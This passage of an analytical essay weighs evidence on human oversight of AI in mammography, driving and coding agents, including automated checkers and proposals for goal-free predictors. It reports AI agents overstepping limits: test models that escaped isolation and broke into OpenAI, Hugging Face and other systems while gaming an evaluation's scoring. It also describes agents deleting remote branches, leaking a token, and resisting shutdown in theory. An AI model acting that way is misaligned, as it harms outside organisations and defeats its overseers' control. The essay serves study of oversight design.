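Their method is for systems that give one recommendation at a time, so it does not cover many uses of language models, although the same changes in behaviour could occur there. Anthropic's comparison of paid testers with its classifier was also short. Each tester took part in only one session, so the comparison gives little idea of how developers would respond after months of seeing the consequences of their own approvals.

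### A trial in breast cancer screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the largest trial from real work, a Swedish study of breast cancer screening called MASAI. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their breast X-rays read in one of two ways. In the standard method, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In the other, an AI system's estimate of cancer risk determined whether one or two radiologists read them, and the system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

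The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, while others grew later.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
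| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Women in the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI method as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they narrowly did. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, so most women's X-rays had only one human reader.

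The improvement in sensitivity probably overstates how many dangerous misses the AI prevented. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, which matches the 29% increase Lund University reports. But those 76 extra detections came with only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that they would have appeared after the study ended, or would never have harmed the patient. The AI group may also have included more women with cancer by chance.

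MASAI compared AI-supported reading with reading by two humans. At least one radiologist read every woman's X-rays, so there was no group in which the AI decided alone. The trial therefore cannot show whether the radiologists lowered the AI's error rate, raised it or left it about the same. Finding out would require comparing the AI's decisions with the radiologists' final ones, and following up the women whom the AI would have cleared or recalled by itself.

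MASAI provides good evidence that a second human reader is not always necessary. For most women, the AI method replaced one of the two readers with software, and the trial ruled out a large rise in interval cancers. The result is more convincing than one from a laboratory study because the radiologists were doing their normal work, in which cancer is rare.

A specificity of 98.5% means about 15 false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women, roughly nine times the number of interval cancers. A simple count of failures would therefore consist mostly of false alarms, which usually do far less harm than a missed cancer.

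### Cars that a driver must supervise

Partial driving automation is a common form of supervised operation. It keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) reported little evidence that these systems prevent crashes.

Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer insurance claims for damage to other vehicles than those without. Adding Nissan's partial automation system brought no further reduction. BMW's system also brought no statistically significant reduction beyond that of the cars' other safety features.

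*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) compared police-reported crashes of Nissan Rogues that had partial automation with those of Rogues that had automatic braking alone. The Rogues with partial automation had 26% fewer rear-end crashes on freeways and similar roads, but 43% fewer on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use the system. If partial automation had prevented the crashes, the difference should have been greatest where drivers used it most.

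On freeways and similar roads, Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 25% fewer lane-departure crashes than cars with only lane departure prevention, and 43% fewer in the dark. Better headlights may explain part of the difference, because the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have them. Their owners may also have been more careful drivers or driven in safer places.

The data did not show whether the system was on when a crash happened, so the studies could have missed a real effect. If drivers used partial automation for a tenth of their miles and it halved the crash rate during those miles, total crashes would fall by only 5%, which would be hard to detect. A 5% increase would be equally hard to detect.

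The cars were also five to 11 years old when IIHS published its findings, and newer systems may work better. More recent insurance research does not show whether they do. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports a March 2026 study in which cars with automatic emergency braking had 13% fewer property damage claims. But that feature intervenes in an emergency, while partial automation steers and controls the speed continuously.

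Automatic braking steps in when the driver makes a mistake, whereas partial automation does the driving and relies on the person to notice its mistakes. Researchers have found clear benefits from automatic braking but not from partial automation. This fits the evidence that people are poor at monitoring machines that usually work, although crash records do not show what the drivers were paying attention to.

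Company figures for newer supervised systems are hard to interpret. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that the safety of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) depends on both the software and the driver supervising it. Companies tend to compare such systems with the average driver instead of with similar drivers in similar cars. That average includes many older cars without modern safety equipment, and people may first use a new system on easier roads or in better weather. A low crash rate could therefore be due to the software, the driver, the car or the driving conditions.

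### Cars without a driver

The best data on driverless cars come from Waymo, which runs robotaxi services in several US cities. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. They matched the human figures to the places, road types and vehicle types in Waymo's service.

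Waymo's cars had significantly fewer injury crashes, including serious ones. The biggest reduction was at intersections, where they had 96% fewer injury crashes involving another vehicle. They did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types studied. This was Waymo's own research, but it passed peer review and used crash reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator.

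Waymo has since published figures covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The rates below come from Waymo's public safety data.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. These numbers are small, but the difference is much too large to be due to chance. In Waymo (2026), the company's June update on its safety record, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute said that consistent results across cities strengthened the conclusions.

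Waymo assumed that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, and it raised the human crash rate to include them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer. Errors in the adjustment could therefore change the size of the benefit but are unlikely to account for all of it.

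The human figures also include drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people driving old cars. That makes sense for estimating what would happen if Waymo replaced ordinary traffic, but an alert driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The comparison leaves out freeways and does not match Waymo and human driving by time of day. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

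These figures are strong evidence that driverless cars can be safer than ordinary human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates. They do not show whether adding a person ready to brake would make those cars even safer. That person might prevent some of the remaining crashes, or cause others by braking at the wrong time.

### Why the two driving results cannot be subtracted

Partial automation with a supervisor brings no clear benefit, while Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes. This doesn't show that the supervisor cancels out an 82% improvement, because the studies differ in much more than the presence of a supervisor.

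| | Partial automation | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Driver assistance in cars from 2013 to 2019 | An automated driving system in use up to June 2026 |
| Roads | Designed mainly for freeways and similar roads | City streets, with freeways excluded |
| Baseline | Similar cars without partial automation | All passenger vehicles in the same areas |
| Human support | A driver responsible for taking over | Remote staff who can advise the system |

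The baselines alone could create a large gap. Suppose drivers in new cars with automatic braking crash half as often as the average driver. A driving system exactly as safe as those drivers would show no improvement over them, but a 50% improvement over the average driver.

Waymo's driverless cars also have human support. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes a letter that Waymo sent to a US senator in February 2026. Remote employees can give a car recommendations, which its driving system can accept or reject. The company said its staff had never driven the cars remotely on public roads. It had a tool for moving a blocked car at up to 2 mph, but staff had used it only in training.

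In Waymo's system, a person recommends and the machine decides, which reverses the roles in a recommend-only system. Waymo's crash rate includes any benefit or harm from this advice, so a company without similar staff might get different results from the same driving software.

Cars can also crash after a remote operator takes over. UA.News, relaying a report by the news site Electrek, describes five such collisions involving Tesla robotaxis. In one, an operator drove a car over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla does not disclose how often operators take over, so we cannot tell from these cases whether operators prevent more crashes than they cause. Operators may also take over mainly when a car is already in a difficult place.

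### Robotaxis with and without safety monitors

A fairer test would compare automated cars on the same streets, with and without a person ready to intervene. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) is the closest comparison and covers driving in San Francisco from about 2020 to 2023. The Cruise figures in this table combine its operations under two permits.

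| | Miles, in millions | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber with human drivers | 139.0 | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Automated cars with safety drivers | 9.2 | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo without drivers | 0.99 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise without drivers | 0.73 | 44 | 60.5 |

Waymo's cars without drivers crashed slightly less often than the cars with safety drivers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With only 14 crashes, Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from about eight to 24 per million miles. Cruise's cars without drivers crashed almost four times as often as the cars with safety drivers, a gap too large to be due to chance.

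But the higher rate for Cruise does not show that removing its drivers caused the extra crashes. The cars with safety drivers came from four companies and included both early and more mature systems. The driverless cars spent more time on the road at night, when traffic was lighter, and still had remote staff monitoring them. Their crash figures also came partly from a national database that included even the most minor collisions, while state reports on the supervised cars covered crashes with damage or injury.

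Crash reports leave out the collisions that safety drivers prevent. In 26 of the 145 supervised crashes, someone had switched off the automated system just before impact, which suggests that the driver noticed a problem but failed to avoid the crash. In 72 of the crashes, the automated car was stationary, so there may have been little the driver could do. Chen and Shladover concluded that the samples were too small to establish which kind of driving was safer.

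Data on Tesla's robotaxis are newer but less complete. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) reports that the service launched in June 2025 with human safety monitors in the cars, and that the cars had been in 14 crashes by February 2026. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) estimates that they had driven about 800,000 miles, which gives 17.5 crashes per million miles. An earlier Electrek estimate, covering the period to November 2025, was similar, at roughly one crash every 55,000 miles, or 18 per million.

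These rates are several times higher than common estimates for human drivers. But robotaxi companies must report even minor contact, while human drivers often don't report small collisions. EVXL acknowledges that the benchmarks do not match. The figures also don't include crashes that the monitors prevented, so they are poor evidence that monitors are ineffective.

*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports the company's figures from July 2026 for cars without monitors. Even if "notable" included every crash with an injury, this distance was too short to show much. At Waymo's estimated injury-crash rate for human drivers in Austin, ordinary drivers would have about 1.2 such crashes in 380,000 miles, and none about 29% of the time.

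By October, Tesla reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. At the same rate, ordinary drivers would have about ten injury crashes over that distance, so Tesla's figure is more informative if its count is complete. But Tesla left out miles with safety monitors, which a comparison would need. It may also remove monitors first where its cars already drive well.

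Cars with test drivers also do a different kind of driving from those in Tesla's commercial service. AutoGuide lists eight crashes of Tesla's Cybercab, a car designed for robotaxi service, and the two that caused injuries involved cars with test drivers at the wheel. Tesla also uses its test cars on highways, while its commercial service keeps to slower streets. Counting injuries would make the test drivers look harmful, even if they had prevented several worse crashes.

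A company could measure the effect of monitors by assigning them at random to cars with the same software on the same routes. The trial would have to be very large because injury crashes are rare. If cars without monitors had one injury crash per million miles, and monitors prevented a third of these, the company would need about 120 million miles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would need almost as many miles as Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver through June 2026.

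### Comparing the evidence

The laboratory experiments test most directly whether giving people the final decision reduces ordinary errors, because they also measured how the AI performed alone. The field data are more realistic, but none isolate the overseer's effect.

| Domain | Baseline | Result | Hypothesis it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments where people were better than the AI (Vaccaro and colleagues) | People alone | The combination did better (g = +0.46) | Supports partial reduction, because the combination also beat the AI alone |
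| Experiments where the AI was better than people (Vaccaro and colleagues) | AI alone | The combination did worse (g = −0.54) | Counts against removal and partial reduction, because human decisions made the overall results worse |
| Breast cancer screening (Gommers and colleagues) | Two radiologists without AI | 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76, and 44% less reading | Does not test the hypotheses directly, because the AI never decided alone |
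| Partial driving automation (Cicchino; IIHS) | Similar cars without partial automation | No convincing reduction in crashes | Compatible with relocation to the driver, but includes no unsupervised cars |
| Driverless cars (Waymo) | Human drivers in the same areas | 82% fewer injury crashes | Does not test the hypotheses, but shows that a system can do well without a driver |
| Robotaxis in San Francisco (Chen and Shladover) | Automated cars with safety drivers, 15.7 crashes per million miles | 14.1 for Waymo and 60.5 for Cruise without drivers | Comes closest to a field test, but cannot separate the drivers' effect from other differences |

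## Which arrangements reduce failures instead of passing them to the overseer?

If an AI system lacks the power to do something dangerous, people are safe from that danger even when nobody is paying attention, which an overseer cannot guarantee. But many systems only give advice and have no dangerous powers to remove. Making them safer means changing how people use the advice or which cases are left to people to judge.

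### Limits that work without anyone watching

The programmer can limit what her clean-up agent is able to do in several ways.

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Changing or deleting files | The agent recommends the wrong folder | The programmer makes every change herself |
| No network access | Sending data out, or deleting files on other computers | The agent deletes files on her own computer | The agent can't download software or look anything up |
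| Reversible deletion | Permanent loss, if someone notices in time | Nobody notices until the files have gone for good | Deleted files keep taking up space in the meantime |

The failure formula applies to a limit as well as to an approval gate. For a limit, the miss rate m is the share of harmful actions it permits, and w is the share of correct actions it blocks. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong, and a limit blocks 90 of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. The programmer then has 585 jobs to do by hand. If she gets 2% of those wrong, her roughly 12 errors and the 10 wrong actions the limit permitted add up to about 22 failures, compared with 100 without the limit.

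A careful person might match those figures on a good day. The limit has the drawback of the 585 jobs, but its m and w don't depend on how tired anyone is, because the software treats the 500th request exactly like the first.

Anthropic describes a similar drawback to running Claude Code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. Sandboxing is safe, but someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the wider computer breaks the isolation. Cutting off network access would have prevented two of the mistakes in the company's internal log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code, from a remote server. In the other, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. But without network access, an agent also couldn't have tidied the server for a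 user who wanted that.

A less burdensome approach is to restrict only the actions that can do lasting damage. In auto mode, Claude Code can read and search files without any check, because doing so changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because developers normally use version control and can undo a bad edit. Auto mode also suspends users' standing permissions for the agent to run any program. Anthropic admits that its list of such permissions is bound to be incomplete, so the agent could still use any that the list misses.

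Unlike the other limits, reversible actions reduce the harm from a failure without changing how often failures happen. If deleted folders stayed in a holding area for 30 days, the programmer would recover the database she uses every day but would probably lose the tax records she opens once a year.

Limiting what an agent can do does not improve its judgement in the tasks it is still allowed to do. An agent with permission to delete folders can still delete the wrong one, and an AI system that reads X-rays can still miss a tumour.

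### Deciding before seeing the advice

One way to stop people from simply following advice is to make them think before they receive it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 online participants. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

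Some participants saw the system's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. These three designs were meant to force them to think. The table shows averages for choosing the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forced to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
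| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced the share of wrong suggestions they followed by a quarter. The formula's m, which also counts people who rejected a wrong suggestion and then chose another wrong ingredient, fell from 92% to 73%. But total accuracy barely changed, because people also seem to have replaced more of the AI's correct suggestions with wrong ones. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the averages imply that w rose from about 28% to 33%. Anyone who had always accepted the AI's choice of ingredient would have been wrong 25% of the time, compared with 43% for those forced to think.

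Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, so their results do not show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants also tended to prefer and trust the designs that left them more exposed to wrong advice. The experiment took about 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would keep thinking carefully or learn to enter any answer just to see the suggestion.

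Recording a judgement first is not enough by itself. The endoscopists in the study of bowel growths did so, and their error rate still rose after they saw the system's wrong answers. Recording a judgement first would also make the programmer do the work she wanted the agent to do, because she would have to inspect the disk herself to judge independently which folders to delete.

### Reviewing a plan instead of each step

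An overseer who approves a whole plan makes fewer decisions than one who approves every step, and she may catch harm that isn't visible in any single step. This could lower m, but only if she reads the plan and recognises the problem.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI-generated plans for writing tasks and the resulting drafts. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving their final verdict, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

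People who examined a plan's assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans. They accepted significantly fewer than people who imagined changes to the plan, but not significantly fewer than people who did neither exercise. The study's summary nevertheless describes examining assumptions as the most effective way to reduce overreliance.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In that analysis, people who examined assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback, compared with those who did neither exercise. The adjusted results exactly reverse the order of the four groups in the unadjusted results. They also reverse the effect of plan quality, indicating that people did better on faulty plans than on sound ones. The researchers may have accidentally modelled wrong answers instead of right ones,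 which would explain both reversals and mean that the adjusted result favours examining assumptions. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for or against examining assumptions.

A more basic problem is that people may not read the plan. Of 12 other people interviewed, five went to the draft first, and three used the plan only for reference. The exercises did make people look at steps they had skipped, so a required question may at least get them to read the plan.

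Ghosh and colleagues did not compare plan review with step-by-step approval, so the effect of switching from one to the other has not been measured. Approving a plan also gives no protection if the agent departs from it. A developer could prevent this by having software block any action outside the approved plan, but the agent would then need new approval whenever something unexpected came up.

### Test errors and shorter sessions

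An organisation can estimate m by planting known errors among an agent's requests, as Reid and colleagues recommend. A useful estimate needs a fair number of errors. If the programmer misses eight of 20 planted errors, her true miss rate for errors of that kind could be from about 19% to 64%. If she misses 40 of 100, the range narrows to about 30% to 50%. To keep the test harmless, the software must discard a planted request even if she approves it.

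Planted errors might also lower m by making errors more common. Suppose the programmer reviews 200 requests a day and two of them are wrong. Adding 20 planted errors would raise the share of wrong requests from 1% to 10% and give her 10% more requests to review. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment with cluttered images, people missed a much smaller share of the tools when tools were common. The programmer might likewise become better at catching the two real errors, though this extrapolates from a simple visual task to a complicated one. She might also become too suspicious and refuse more correct requests, which would raise w.

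The overseer would probably need to learn about each planted error right after her decision. Beck and colleagues showed people wrong figures at the start of their emissions experiment, but this did not make the participants more careful, perhaps because nobody told them the figures were wrong.

Shorter sessions are meant to keep the miss rate, m, from rising as people tire. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue, among other measures. The gain depends on how much of m comes from fatigue. Even if fatigue caused the entire decline in refusals among Claude Code's paid testers, and short sessions prevented it, m would fall only from 95% to 83%.

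Rotation could also make some errors harder to catch. An overseer who approved copying a database in the morning may remember it when the agent asks to delete the copy that afternoon, but a colleague who has just taken over won't know about it unless the request includes what happened earlier. Measuring whether the benefit of fresh attention outweighs this loss of memory would require long tasks in which overseers change partway through.

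### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

All of these measures keep a person involved in every case or plan. On average, that does worse than leaving everything to either the person or the AI, whichever is better alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that automatically adds new studies, puts the average loss at 0.35, compared with 0.23 on the same scale in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the loss may not have grown. According to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, only three of the more than 100 experiments in Vaccaro's analysis divided the work between the person and the AI.

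An experiment shows why dividing cases might work better. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with an AI system's estimates, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. They compared the answers with the combined opinion of five senior chest radiologists, because many of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

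The AI's estimates were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them to the radiologists did not improve their accuracy on average. Showing them the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI's estimates.

The researchers estimated how the radiologists weighed the two sources. Odds are another way to write a probability, so that 80% becomes 4 to 1. In logarithms, the radiologists' new estimates roughly followed this rule:

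new log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × log of the AI's evidence

Here the AI's evidence is the factor by which its estimate alone would multiply the odds. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient is 70% likely to have a condition, and the AI's estimate would multiply the odds by four. If that evidence were independent of her own, she should raise her estimate to about 90%, but the rule raises it only to 75%.

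The radiologist's evidence and the AI's are usually not independent, because both come from the same X-ray, and this leads to a more damaging mistake. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients and the AI puts one patient's risk at 40%. That would worry someone who has not seen the X-ray, but a radiologist who has noticed a shadow on it may already put the risk at 60%. If the AI has analysed the same shadow and still gives only 40%, she may have reason to lower her estimate, but she will raise it if she compares the 40% with the usual 10%. When the AI gave estimates between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised theirs, although correct use of the information would have lowered them.

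The AI's advice helped radiologists when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. But when the AI is confident, it can often settle the case by itself. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most patients should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate. If radiologists learned to combine the AI's estimate with their own information correctly, many more patients should go to a radiologist who has AI help.

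*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. If a person and an AI system have much of the same information, assistance is never the best design, and as the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the person working alone to the AI working alone.

### How much does dividing cases help?

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) measured the gain on a different task, judging whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They first showed an AI system's estimates to 1,501 people, who each judged 30 statements and could look things up online. This gave them the share of statements that people judged correctly at each level of AI confidence.

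When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, its answer was no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it. Overconfidence was part of the reason, since 29% of the statements people called definitely false were true. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely undecided.

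The best division lets the AI settle statements outside the 33% to 69% range and leaves the rest to people. The researchers used the first experiment to predict the accuracy of several designs. The table also includes the accuracy of accepting the AI's answer every time.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Wrong answers in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI help | 67.3% | 3,270 |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 2,670 |
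| People who see every AI estimate | 73.5% | 2,650 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.8% | 2,520 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 75.1% | 2,490 |

In the formula, m is 1 and w is 0 for every case the AI settles, because all of its errors stand and nobody can overturn its correct answers. This is a worthwhile tradeoff when the AI is confident, since it then makes few errors and has many correct answers to protect. In uncertain cases, accuracy depends on how often people are right, and showing them the AI's estimate raised total accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

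In a second experiment with new participants, the results for each of the five designs were within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. That margin is as large as the predicted gain from dividing cases instead of showing people every estimate, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The best division still performed significantly better than the AI alone.

The gain may not last. The experiments took place in 2024 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could not search the web. The researchers used the participants' behaviour in those experiments to estimate the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from 2026. They estimated that the best design would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

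Dividing cases by confidence also fails if the AI is confident and wrong. The clean-up tool that had never seen a folder unopened for a year gave the programmer's tax records a 99.99% chance of being disposable, so under this arrangement it would delete them without asking. A company would need to check that the AI's confidence is justified on the cases it will handle, and keep checking as those cases change. The company could also require much higher confidence before letting the AI decide on actions that nobody can undo.

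### When a program does the checking

An automated checker is a program, often another AI model, that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. It can examine every action without tiring. Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did.

Anthropic's checker works in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and tends to block uncertain cases. In an early test, this filter missed 6.6% of actions that went beyond what an employee had wanted and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower stage rechecked the flagged actions, which cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

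By the failure formula, the filter alone would reduce wrong outcomes only if more than about 8% of actions went too far. With both stages, the threshold is about 0.5%, compared with about 16% for the people who answered Hossain and colleagues' approval prompts. The comparison is rough because the tests used different actions. It may understate the checker's advantage, because a wrongful block usually does little harm. The agent receives the reason for the block and can try another approach, and the checker escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

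The main objection is that the checker may make the same mistakes as the agent. Both are Claude models, and if both have learned that folders with a certain name are disposable, the checker will approve the agent's proposal to delete one. The 17% miss rate partly accounts for this because it comes from 52 real mistakes by Claude. But Anthropic collected those mistakes from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The test leaves out mistakes that people overlooked, so the true miss rate could be higher.

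Anthropic tries to make the checker more independent by limiting what it sees. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the checker to approve something, and instructions hidden in a web page can't reach the checker directly. Davidov had no such protection when he took the agent's word that files were temporary and approved deleting them. But the checker also lacks some useful facts. If the agent asks to cancel a particular job, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

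A checker also moves trust from the overseer to another model. If developers stop looking because they rely on it, its errors will reach their files unnoticed. But m and w are much easier to measure for a program than for a person. A company can run thousands of known dangerous commands through a checker overnight, which would tire a person, and repeat the test whenever the agent or the checker changes.

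Such a test covers only the dangers someone thought to include. Using a checker from another developer might reduce the shared blind spots, but different developers' models learn from much of the same text. To measure how much it helps, a company would have to test both checkers on the same agent's mistakes, including those discovered only because they caused damage.

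## Does removing goal-pursuit prevent the worst failures, even if ordinary errors remain?

Removing goal-pursuit could prevent failures in which a system keeps working towards a result after people try to stop it, even if ordinary errors stayed as common as before. One failure of that kind might do more harm than thousands of ordinary errors such as wrongly deleted folders. The argument is plausible, but the best-known design for a highly capable system without goals is still mostly theoretical, and people have strong reasons to turn systems that only give advice into agents that act.

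### The argument from severity

Suppose a company's agents make 100 ordinary errors a year, each doing one unit of harm. Each year the company also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of the agents, in which case they would do a million units of harm. The expected harm is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 units a year. A restriction that adds 50 ordinary errors a year but cuts the chance of losing control to 1 in 100,000 would lower the expected harm to 150 + 10 = 160 units.

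This restriction raises the number of errors by half, so it would look harmful if we only counted failures. A trial probably wouldn't show the benefit either, because the company would have to wait 1,000 years on average to see one disaster.

The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster, which I invented. Even if the restriction removed that chance completely, it would be worth 50 extra errors only if the chance had been above 1 in 20,000 a year. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody knows how likely a loss of control is. They argue for precaution anyway because the risk is so severe, and cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of catastrophe from superhuman AI above 10%. These are opinions rather than measurements, but even a far lower chance could justify a restriction that causes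 extra errors, if the restriction worked.

The worst failures require goal-pursuit because they involve resisting correction, which ordinary errors do not. An AI system that misses a tumour on an X-ray will not interfere when the patient gets a second opinion. A system that selects plans for their effect on a goal may resist correction, because switching it off would stop it from reaching the goal. Avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so this behaviour can arise without anyone programming it in.

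Bengio and colleagues argue that to be dangerous, an agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goal-directedness. They claim that removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. They define a goal-directed system as one that prefers some outcomes to others, all else being equal. For example, a chess program prefers winning to losing, while a program trained only to estimate probabilities accurately has no preference about what happens.

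Approval gates and permission limits restrict only how an agent can affect the world. As Yudkowsky warned Karnofsky, a system that only makes recommendations can still have a goal and choose its advice to serve that goal. Removing the goal is therefore a different restriction from requiring a person's approval.

### Agents that got out of a test

In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. They also accessed systems at other organisations.

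The agents do not seem to have had a goal of their own. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believed the agents had acted only to solve the evaluation, without malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who had helped investigate said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The research organisation METR, which investigated the incident with Redwood Research, later found that the agents seemed mainly to be working out how the evaluation scored them.

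A ban on systems that set their own goals might have missed the agents in July, which did their damage while pursuing an objective that people had given them. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, distinguish systems that achieve set objectives, systems that also adapt to change, and systems that develop their own objectives. They oppose the third kind when it operates without responsible human oversight.

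The incident is strong evidence that agents can take a series of unauthorised actions against real organisations in pursuit of a goal. A system that could only print advice would not have done this by itself. But OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for a test of their cybersecurity skills, so the incident does not show how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way. The harm also fell far short of the catastrophe that Bengio and colleagues fear.

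It also shows that a limit on an agent's actions helps only while the limit holds. OpenAI had tried to isolate these agents, but its controls were weak and its staff did not compensate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had appeared more than two months earlier. OpenAI concluded that the models' aims were as much at fault as its security.

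Bengio and colleagues think that rewarding systems for results encourages such behaviour, but whether it did so here is an open question. METR and Redwood's first investigation could not settle it, partly because OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, August 2026). The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

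### A predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which would estimate what is true and what would happen, without preferring any outcome. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

The system gives each theory a weight based on how well it fits the data and how simple it is:

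weight of a theory ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

It then averages the theories' predictions by weight. Suppose two equally simple theories explain the programmer's 40-gigabyte folder equally well. One is that it contains leftover files, and the other is that it contains a live database. A model trained in the usual way might use only the first theory and predict that deletion is safe, but a Scientist AI should predict a 50% chance of losing a database.

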